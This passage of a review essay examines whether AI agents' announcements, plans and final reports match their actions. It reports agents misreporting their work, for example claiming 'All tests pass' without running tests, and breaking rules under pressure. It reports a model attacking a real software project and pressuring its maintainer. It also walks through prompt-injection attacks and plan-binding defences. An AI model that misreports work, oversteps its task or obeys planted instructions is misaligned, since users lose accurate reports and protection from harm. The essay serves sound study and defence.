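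The researchers first compared the model's moves with where it "believed" it was. They trained small classifiers to estimate this belief from the model's internal activity, and used its past choices to infer how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best move given the estimated belief. For example, the belief might give 80% probability to one cell and 20% to another. If moving right is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, it is worth 0.8 on average. If moving up is worth 0 from the first and 2 from the second, it is worth 0.4 on average. The gap is then 0 if the model moves right and 0.4 if it moves up.

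Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its estimated beliefs was 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning did not appear to give the model a sharper picture of its position, because the classifiers located that position less precisely afterwards. The inferred values were rough, predicting only 29% of moves from new positions without reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also fitted these values separately for the two conditions, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the fitting. The comparison involves no announcement, so it does not measure say-do consistency.

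A second experiment is closer to the question about statements. The researchers interrupted the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each, forced an immediate answer, and recorded how probable each move was. They counted the preference as settled at the first point after which the most probable move never changed. For 753 decisions, they also found a concluding sentence that named the final move, with no later sentence naming another. The preference settled before this sentence in all but one of them (99.87%), and the median lead was 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

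Part of this lead follows from the definitions, since a concluding sentence naturally comes late. The text usually mentioned possible moves much earlier, and only 37% of decisions settled before the first mention. The model had therefore often written about its options before its preference stopped changing.

The finding implies that the concluding sentence rarely decided the move, but text can still influence the model's choice. When the researchers gave the model a map along with reasoning it had written for a different decision, it favoured the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67. In another test, they inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was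 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

These results suggest that the timing of an announcement matters, even though the Sincerity premise does not require the announcement to cause the action. A statement written after the model's preference has settled can report that preference. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, so an announcement at that stage would have been little better than a guess unless making it had changed what the model did next. These results come from one model in a simple grid, and other agents may settle on their actions earlier or later.

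### Commitments that every agent makes

A general commitment covers many possible actions without specifying any of them. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such commitments in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, a study of whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. They used three open models and workplace scenarios from twelve regulated fields.

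In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario with several options, often including a deadline or a manager pushing for a shortcut. Finally, they challenged its choice and recorded whether it still complied. Another language model rated the strength of the original commitment from 1 to 5.

All 5,760 runs scored at least 4. In the standard set-up, where the agent also had a written persona and memories of resisting pressure, it still ended up breaking the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma4-31B, 5.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash.

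These failure rates are low, but the agents professed strong commitment to complying in every run, so an operator could not have used their statements to identify the failures. Without the persona and memories, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but it still professed strong commitment.

The wording of the question probably contributed to this, because almost any assistant will say that it follows policy. Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the particular scenario might separate the runs better, though they did not test one. The agents also faced new pressure after making the commitment, so some may have failed because their intention changed, which bears on the Persistence premise more than on Sincerity.

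### Stated and revealed preferences

Other researchers ask a model which values it favours and compare the answer with its choices in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define a deviation as a case where the principle a model most often favours in general differs from the one it most often follows in context. For example, they asked a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. On average, adding context changed the probability of following a principle by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

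Some of these deviations are hard to interpret. In the nurse example, a model that avoids stereotypes has no neutral pronoun to choose. Another pair of questions asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, then had the model play a character choosing a date. The model's two answers can differ without being inconsistent, because a character may not share the preferences of people in general.

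The options a model is given can change the result completely. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by choosing between them in pairs. They derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

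When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the ranking then left out its weak preferences. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and correlations fell to around zero or below. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on whether the questions allow neutral answers. A low correlation may only mean that the model has no firm order of values.

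Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for Claude models. Reminding an agent of its declared values may therefore do little to make it follow them.

Models' written advice also matches their stated values only weakly. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values they would encourage when advising someone on a personal dilemma, and then had them write the advice. A language model judged which values the advice supported. The models' stated values and their advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.3. Having the models reason through the dilemma beforehand lowered the score for three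 of them and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. The judge agreed with human annotators only moderately well (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the apparent mismatch is probably due to misreading, as in the poker study.

### An attack that the model called harmful

An agent's judgement about a particular action can also fail to predict what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project outside the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

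In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published a series of simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model would have relied on just before the attack, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue its task from this edited summary with simulated tools. Separately, starting from the same summary, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

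The added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back because it suspected a test. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models. Okcu and colleagues saw a similar gap in three decisions where their model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

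Mythos 5 did not act against a stated decision in these replays, because it had not said that it would leave the maintainer alone, and the text it was working from did not include its answers to the separate questions. While working, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, or did not consider harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may apply less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not have enough information about its training to check this.

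An interview may therefore not reliably show what an agent will do, because it gives the model a different task, and the model may draw on considerations that play no part in its work. Gu and colleagues found that models tend to keep their choices consistent with an earlier answer in the same conversation, so they used a new conversation for each question. An answer that stays in the agent's working text might influence its actions more than one given in a separate interview, but the replays did not test this.

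### Naming the next action

Statements that name the next action predict what an agent will do far more reliably than statements of principle. The poker agents contradicted 1% or 2% of their stated decisions, and the agents under workplace pressure broke 3% to 6% of their commitments, but these rates alone understate the difference. A person could tell from the decision line which of several moves a poker agent would make, but reading the commitments was no more useful for prediction than assuming that every agent would comply.

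These studies used different models and tasks, and none varied only how specific the statement was. The poker decision was specific, but it also came immediately before the action and stayed in the agent's working text, and the agent had no reason to mislead anyone. That last condition matters a great deal, since agents in the repeated games announced an exact move for the coming round and still made a different one about half the time.

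When a coding agent has nothing to gain by misleading its user, the evidence supports the Sincerity premise for the agent's next step but not much beyond it. In the auth.ts task, "Next I'll edit the expiry check" predicts the agent's actions better than "I won't weaken your tests", although the user probably cares more about the tests. The user could get a more reliable warning by having the agent announce every change to a test file just before making it.

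## How plans and reports depart from the work in long tasks

A coding session can easily run to sixty tool calls, and few users will read an announcement before each one. They are more likely to read a plan at the start and a report at the end. The plan is a good guide to the work only if the agent keeps to it or mentions any changes (Persistence), and if it includes whatever the user would object to (Coverage).

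### Scoring a run against a plan

Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents follow a plan in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs from real software projects. They used four models and eight plan settings. The standard plan was to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the fix. A program labeled each action with a phase, and its labels for 320 actions agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators.

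The plan compliance score has three components, each with a maximum of 1.

- *Phases covered* is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- *Order kept* is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- *Nothing added* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined.

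The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a low value for one component pulls down the whole score.

In the auth.ts task, the agent ran the project's tests, read two files, edited one and ran the tests again. Under the standard plan, reproduction and validation require new tests, so running existing ones counts as an addition. The agent covered two of the four phases, which gives 0.5. It did those two in order, but the missing phases also lower the order component to 0.5. If the two test runs count as one extra kind of phase, the third component is 4/5, or 0.8. The overall score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.58.

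That is a low score for a sensible repair. An agent that wrote its reproduction test before looking for the relevant code, then patched and validated, would score 0.91, because three of its four phases are in order and it added no others. Liu and colleagues show a run with this ordering that failed to fix the bug. The score measures only how closely a run matches a plan, so a good run can score low.

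### Differences between models

The table gives average scores for a plan that also asked for a short summary of changes at the end. For every model except DeepSeek-R1, adding the summary barely changed the overall score. The three component columns cover runs that fixed the bug.

| Model | Phases covered | Order kept | Nothing added | Overall, bug fixed | Overall, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
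| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Devstral-small covered nearly every phase in order but often also ran existing tests. The DeepSeek models left phases out but added almost nothing. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the standard plan more closely on hard ones.

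A high score does not prove that the plan guided the agent. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs, presumably out of habits learned in training. The plan may still help a user predict the agent, as long as it describes what the agent would do anyway. But compliance fell by 13% on average on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, and agents gave up early on reproducing the bug. A plan may therefore be a worse guide to difficult, unfamiliar work, where a user might most want one.

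In one setting, Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps in case its influence faded. All the models fixed more bugs with these reminders, which kept them from drifting into irrelevant parts of the project. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. The reminders may have helped those models by keeping them focused on the repair.

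All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but an incomplete plan hurt more than having no plan. Omitting validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly because it relied on that phase to find and correct faulty patches. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan omitted reproduction than when they had no plan. This is better evidence that plans influence agents than a high compliance score is. The harm varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan omitted validation, and many of DeepSeek-R1's failures came from badly formatted tool calls. When a plan put patching before reproduction, agents tended not to follow that order.

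The researchers supplied all of these plans. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, since it would probably choose steps that suit its habits. But an agent often states its plan before it has read any code, so it may have more reason to depart from it.

### Plans that agents declared themselves

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied agents' self-declared plans in 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects. The sessions, about 83% of which used Claude Code, contained 355,942 tool calls. The researchers could recover a plan from only 2,646 of the 5,475 sessions with any tool calls, so about half had no recognizable plan for the agent to follow.

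They used a language model to extract planned steps from the agents' prose and took others directly from task lists. They then sorted planned steps, tool calls and claims in the final report into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. *Divergence* measures how far the log departs from the plan:

divergence = 1 − (longest series of planned steps found in the log in the same order) / (number of planned steps)

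Other actions may come between the matching steps. In the auth.ts task, the illustrative plan is to execute, read, write and execute. The log contains these four steps in order, so divergence is 0. If the agent had skipped the final test run, three of the four steps would match and divergence would be 0.25.

Divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. A step counts as abandoned only if its type of action never occurred, so this measure would miss the skipped test run in the example, because the agent had already executed something earlier.

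Both measures can also miss a more serious departure. Repairing the expiry check and loosening a test both count as "writing", so an agent that announced the repair but loosened the test would have a divergence of 0. Other errors make agents look less faithful to their plans than they were. In a sample checked by hand, 33 of the 171 steps the model extracted were not in the agent's text, and an invented step can easily look like one the agent had abandoned.

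Which statement counts as the plan also matters. Agents tend to write task lists early, in terms of the user's request, and prose plans later, after reading some code. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed only weakly (0.28, where 1 is full agreement). The 27.7% figure shows that users would often be wrong to assume that an agent will take every kind of step it mentions. But it is not a rate of broken announcements, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled all the plans from a session, and a step that the agent openly replaced could still count as abandoned.

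### Actions outside the plan

The median plan had six steps, while the median session had 59 actions. Most unplanned actions are probably routine, such as file reads. Only 0.3% of all actions matched the researchers' patterns for irreversible commands, but that was 1,148 commands. The divergence scores don't show whether agents had announced them.

Complaints give a better idea of what users mind. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the same public collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes and gone beyond the request in 10%, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. A complete announcement would have given these developers a chance to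 object sooner. The researchers did not classify episodes by whether the agent had announced the action, so the complaints show what announcements need to cover but not how often they leave it out.

Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution in the conversation. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. About 90% of all episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust without damaging the system, though the lack of damage may be partly because developers were watching closely enough to object.

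### What the final report leaves out

A self-report comes too late to prevent an unwanted action, but it could still tell the user about one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used two measures of how much of the log these reports convey. *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. *Recoverability* is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. To estimate it, they gave a language model the report, had it list the actions the report implied, and compared the number of actions of each type with the number in the log. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

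In the auth.ts task, the agent reported "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now". The report mentions the edit and the last test run but omits the other three of the five actions, so omission is 0.6. A reader could infer one write and one execution from it. Recoverability is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the inferred list and the log, which is 4/7, or about 0.57.

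In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.20. Much of this is due to brevity, since the median report made four claims. A reader who inferred four actions from a session of 59, all correctly, would score only 0.13 on recoverability. A report that listed every file the agent read would score much better but be less useful.

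The study also uses a *repair* index to measure whether reports are closer to the plan than to the work when the two differ. The index is the share of the report's claims that match the plan in order, minus the share that match the log in order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but only reads and writes, then reports all three. All three claims match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 0.33.

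Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the index had a median of 0 and was positive in 39% of sessions. It rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), and in the most divergent sessions, reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the index cannot be positive. The result for sessions where agents departed from the plan is more informative, because the definitions don't require a report to resemble an abandoned plan. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship. The index compares only broad types of action, so a positive value doesn't prove that a report is false.

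### "All tests pass"

In one session in the study, the agent reported, "All tests pass." The log for that session contained twelve actions, all of them reads or executions. Every execution was a text search through the test files, so the agent never ran the tests. In another session, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log contained only commands that inspected earlier work. A user who read only the reports would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

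Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such claims were, but this part of their method failed validation. When simple matching rules could not classify a claim, they had a language model judge whether the log supported it. A human coder checked 99 of these judgements and accepted 36 of the claims, while the model had accepted 66. Agreement was only 0.185 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were claims that the model accepted and the coder rejected.

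The procedure classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The model accepted claims too readily, so the researchers treated this figure as a lower bound and drew no conclusions from it. This error affects the omission figure less, because wrongly accepting a claim can only make a report look more complete.

Yang and colleagues provide a firmer estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. The similarity to the 35.3% figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of claims rather than reports.

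The researchers also studied 339 claims from cases where the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. A user who checked only the test results would have found the report convincing.

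Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. Nine of the agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the theory of cheap talk, since an agent has little reason to invent a failure.

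### When departing from a plan is good work

*Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 work by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, raises a serious objection to treating every departure from a plan as a fault. Suchman criticized AI researchers for treating plans as models of the actions that follow from them. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because travellers can see it for themselves. A plan can likewise leave out detail because people look at their circumstances as they act. On this view, a plan is a resource for deciding what to do, and a competent person may depart from it.

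Several of the results fit this view. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction when a bug was easy, and agents ignored an unhelpful order of phases. Divergence from the plan also had no detectable relationship with whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), though there could still be a modest effect in either direction. Later edits are also a rough measure of quality, since developers rewrite good code for other reasons and may not notice bad code.

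But Suchman's comparison fits the agent better than the user. The agent reads the files and error messages as it goes, while a user who has left it to work has only the plan. The agent can sensibly drop a step it finds unnecessary, but the user will assume the step was done unless the agent mentions the change. A sentence such as "I skipped the reproduction test because the bug report already included one" would be enough.

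Departing from a plan is therefore a problem only when the agent doesn't announce it. Neither of the studies of plans counted how often agents announced their changes, so they can't show how often the Persistence premise fails. They do show that users can't rely on the report to reveal unannounced changes, because it usually omits most of the work and tends to reflect the original plan when the agent has strayed from it. Finding out late can create extra work. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, all of which involved a problem the user had noticed, dealing with a misleading claim took a median of three further messages from the user and almost six minutes of recorded agent time.

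An agent also has to notice a departure from its plan before it can report it. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place found the error only after the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts, and its first fix failed. Asking that agent to report any change of plan would probably not have helped, because its record showed that the upload had succeeded as planned. It needed to check the pull request before reporting that the work was done.

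## Systems that hold an agent to its declared plan

Binding an agent to its declared plan prevents unannounced departures, because software carries out the declared steps and refuses any others. Most designers of such systems wanted to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger plants an instruction in an email, web page or file in the hope that the model will read and follow it. If the plan is complete before the agent reads anything from outside, a planted instruction cannot add a step. The same design also gives the user an announced plan that the agent cannot depart from.

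### One request under two designs

Suppose a user writes "Email Ana the latest invoice". The invoices are on a shared web page, where an attacker has left a comment telling any AI assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. In the ordinary reason-act-observe loop, the task could go wrong like this:

1. The model declares a plan to open the page, find the latest invoice and email it to Ana.
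2. It calls a tool to open the page, which brings the comment into its prompt.
3. The model takes the comment for an instruction and emails the customer list to the attacker.
4. It emails Ana the invoice and reports that it has done so.

The model may have been disposed to follow the plan when it wrote it, and the report is true but incomplete. But the plan was only advice in the model's prompt, where it competed with the comment, and no software checked the extra email against the plan.

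A binding system divides the work differently:

1. A planner, usually a language model, receives the user's request and a list of the available tools. It does not see the page.
2. It writes a complete plan: open the page, pick out the latest invoice, look up Ana's address in the user's contacts, and send her the invoice.
3. An executor runs these steps. To find the latest invoice on a cluttered page, it can pass the page to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
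4. The comment reaches only the second model. It might make that model return the wrong invoice, but the plan has no step for sending a customer list, so the executor never sends one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from computer security. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the executor takes but cannot add new ones.

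How strictly a plan constrains an agent depends on the executor. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe executors that range from simple code to a reactive agent that receives one step at a time. A reactive agent could still obey a planted instruction while working on its step, so they recommend giving it only the tools that the step requires. While it looks for the invoice, for example, it should have no tool for sending email.

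### Fixed steps and tracked data

The simplest binding plan is a fixed list of tool calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and the assistant fills in the email body after reading the calendar. An instruction planted in the calendar cannot add a third call, but it can change the email's content.

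The danger is greater when outside text supplies the recipient. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating a privileged model that plans from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that his address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

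The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the approach with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder.

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.
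2. An interpreter runs the program and tags the email as untrusted, since a stranger could have written it.
3. The interpreter gives the address the same tag, because the address came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, it applies a policy that allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the user's policies do not already list the address as trusted, it can ask the user to approve the message.

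In the invoice example, Ana's address would pass this check if it came from the user's contacts, but not if it came from the shared page.

### Checking actions against a reference plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) leaves the agent in its ordinary loop and checks each tool call before it takes effect. A separate planner, which receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, lists the calls the task should need. The software compares each call the agent attempts with this list, allowing exact matches and blocking unlisted tools. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

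The researchers tested PlanGuard on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. The 72.8% rate is unusually high because the researchers had told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless actions. Without the judging model, it would have blocked 27% of them in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" versus "lastweek".

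The judging model is also the weak point. If the agent in the invoice example tried to email the customer list, the email tool would be on the reference list and only the arguments would differ, so the judge would have to decide. The judge's inputs include the reasoning the agent wrote before the call, which the planted comment may have influenced. The benchmark may not test this case thoroughly, because it has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks presumably called for a tool outside the reference list.

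### Compiling a program for a website

Websites are harder to plan for, because an agent often learns what it can do on a page only after opening it. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* with a system called Baya. For each website, they built by hand a documented list of operations, such as searching for products or updating a profile. A coding agent then turns the user's request into a Python program that uses only these operations. The agent tests the program on simulated responses, without access to the real site, and a separate process runs the program there.

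If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times. The coding agent sees only error messages that the website's trusted code generates, such as a note that a required field is missing, and not reviews, posts or other text that an attacker could have written.

### Attack rates and completed tasks

The best figures available here for CaMeL come from re-runs by other researchers. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 openly available models, 13 of them small, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks. They also ran IPIGuard, which plans a fixed graph of tool calls, and their own system, CapLite. In CapLite, the model proposes a plan, but fixed rules decide what the model may do. The software accepts a recipient, an amount or a file only if the user's request states it or the user confirms it. For the invoice request, CapLite would have to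 ask about Ana's address, because the request gives only her name. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a second re-run of CaMeL.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful attacks without binding | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIGuard, run by Xu and colleagues | 3.1% | 16.7% | 40.1% | 59.4% |
| CaMeL, run by Xu and colleagues | 0.1% (20 of 13,935) | 16.7% | 24.9% | 59.4% |
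| CaMeL, run for *SecureClaw* | 0% (0 of 629) | Not compared | 29.9% (29 of 97) | Not compared |
| CapLite | 0% (0 of 13,935) | 16.7% | 28.1% | 59.4% |
| PlanGuard | 0% | 72.8% | Measured false alarms instead | Measured false alarms instead |
| Baya | 0% | 16.2% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Baya is compared with a reactive agent that had the same list of operations. A reactive agent that could use only the browser did worse on both measures, with 25.5% of attacks succeeding and 55.1% of tasks completed. These attack figures count any attack that influenced the agent's behaviour. Attacks achieved their final goal at most 5.6% of the time in any combination of model and website, even against the reactive agents.

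The zero attack success rates mostly confirm that the software works, since an attack that needs an unplanned step has to fail if the software refuses every such step. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) add in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that the usual benchmarks use fixed attack texts, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Xu and colleagues did try two attacks aimed at CapLite's design, and both failed every time.

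Task completion rates vary much more, and the planner's ability seems to be a large part of the reason. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts, depending on the model. Neither re-run supports the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) of CaMeL's original task performance as comparable to that of other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in completed tasks from using a multi-agent version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. Baya completed more tasks than the reactive agents, but it cost twice as much as the reactive agent that had the same operations and took 327 seconds per task instead of 87.

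### Declared planning modes

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents keep to their plans without enforcement and whether enforcement improves their work when nobody attacks, neither of which the security tests show. The study used three open models on four benchmarks. Each agent chose a planning mode and wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every declared step in order, allowing other actions in between.

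The declared structure survived in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest rate, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and DeepSeek-V4 had the highest, on the web benchmark WebArena. The paper's text and table give different figures for WebArena, but the overall range is almost the same with either.

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. In ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

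Some decline is inevitable because the test counts one missed step as failure. An agent with an independent 85% chance of completing each step would finish 44% of five-step plans and 23% of nine-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld was steeper, perhaps partly because agents had at most 24 actions per task. The judgement is difficult even for people. Two annotators who checked 100 ALFWorld runs had an agreement of only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

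Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with an executor built for each planning mode. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan as advice in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined: follows a fixed plan | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential: revises the remaining plan after each step | 0.63 | 0.40 |
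| Hierarchical: splits the task into subgoals for separate workers | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search: tries several plans and keeps the best result | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| The mode that the model chose for each task | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, compare the advisory plan with the executor that did best on each benchmark. The gains were smaller when the model chose the mode itself. Its choices suited individual tasks no better than random picks in the same proportions.

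The predefined executor comes closest to binding the agent to its plan, and it improved on the advisory plan by only 0.08 and 0.01. The more successful executors revised their plans, divided up the work or made several attempts. The search executor tried about three plans per task on ALFWorld, each from a fresh start. Extra attempts do not fully explain its advantage, since it also beat the best of three ordinary runs. But an agent cannot reset a real mailbox after trying a plan that sends an email. The study therefore supports building a plan's structure into the software, but gives much weaker support for forbidding the agent to change the plan.

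### When the work turns up a surprise

A fixed plan can fail for harmless reasons. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to plot last week's sales from a billing service. The plan uses an address that the service has since replaced. The agent needs to look up the new one, but if it is strictly bound to its plan, it can only repeat the failed call. Debugging raises the same problem at almost every step. An agent can plan to run the tests, read the failures, and fix the code, but which files it must read and change next depends on each failure.

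A planner can add branches for the problems it foresees. To handle other problems, it needs information about what went wrong, which could let an attacker influence the new plan. Baya's restricted error messages are a compromise, and they help only when the original goal still makes sense. Baya cannot carry out a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the steps have to come from the email.

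Benchmarks contain few tasks that require replanning. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions, and Chow and colleagues cite an analysis that found none in WebArena. Holding an agent to its plan may therefore reduce success in everyday work more than these success rates suggest. Replanning also matters for the argument that words are enough, because each revised plan is a new announcement, and a user who read the original may not have seen it.

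### Clicks that depend on the page

A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a certain point on the screen could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for everything the agent might encounter, and a separate model reports what is on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and improved the results of smaller open models by up to 19%.

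An attacker can still steer the agent by changing what it sees. Many of these programs include a step to find and close a cookie pop-up. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site while taking only actions that were in the plan. Baya avoids most of this problem by replacing clicks with named operations, but somebody has to define and maintain those operations for each website.

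### Harmful values in permitted steps

Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, and a planted instruction makes it report a much larger amount. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo checks where the recipient came from but not where the amount came from, so the payment would go through. The same policy can also block legitimate payments, such as when the user says "pay the bill from this sender" and the account number appears only in the bill.

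User approval helps only if it is specific enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare approving a tool with approving an exact call. In one case, Alice approves a reply, and the software then permits the agent's next email. The agent obeys a planted instruction and emails her private data first. This uses up the permission, so the software blocks the reply she approved. If Alice's approval covers only the exact message, the attacker can no longer obtain the data this way, though the timing of messages can still reveal whether the data matches her reply.

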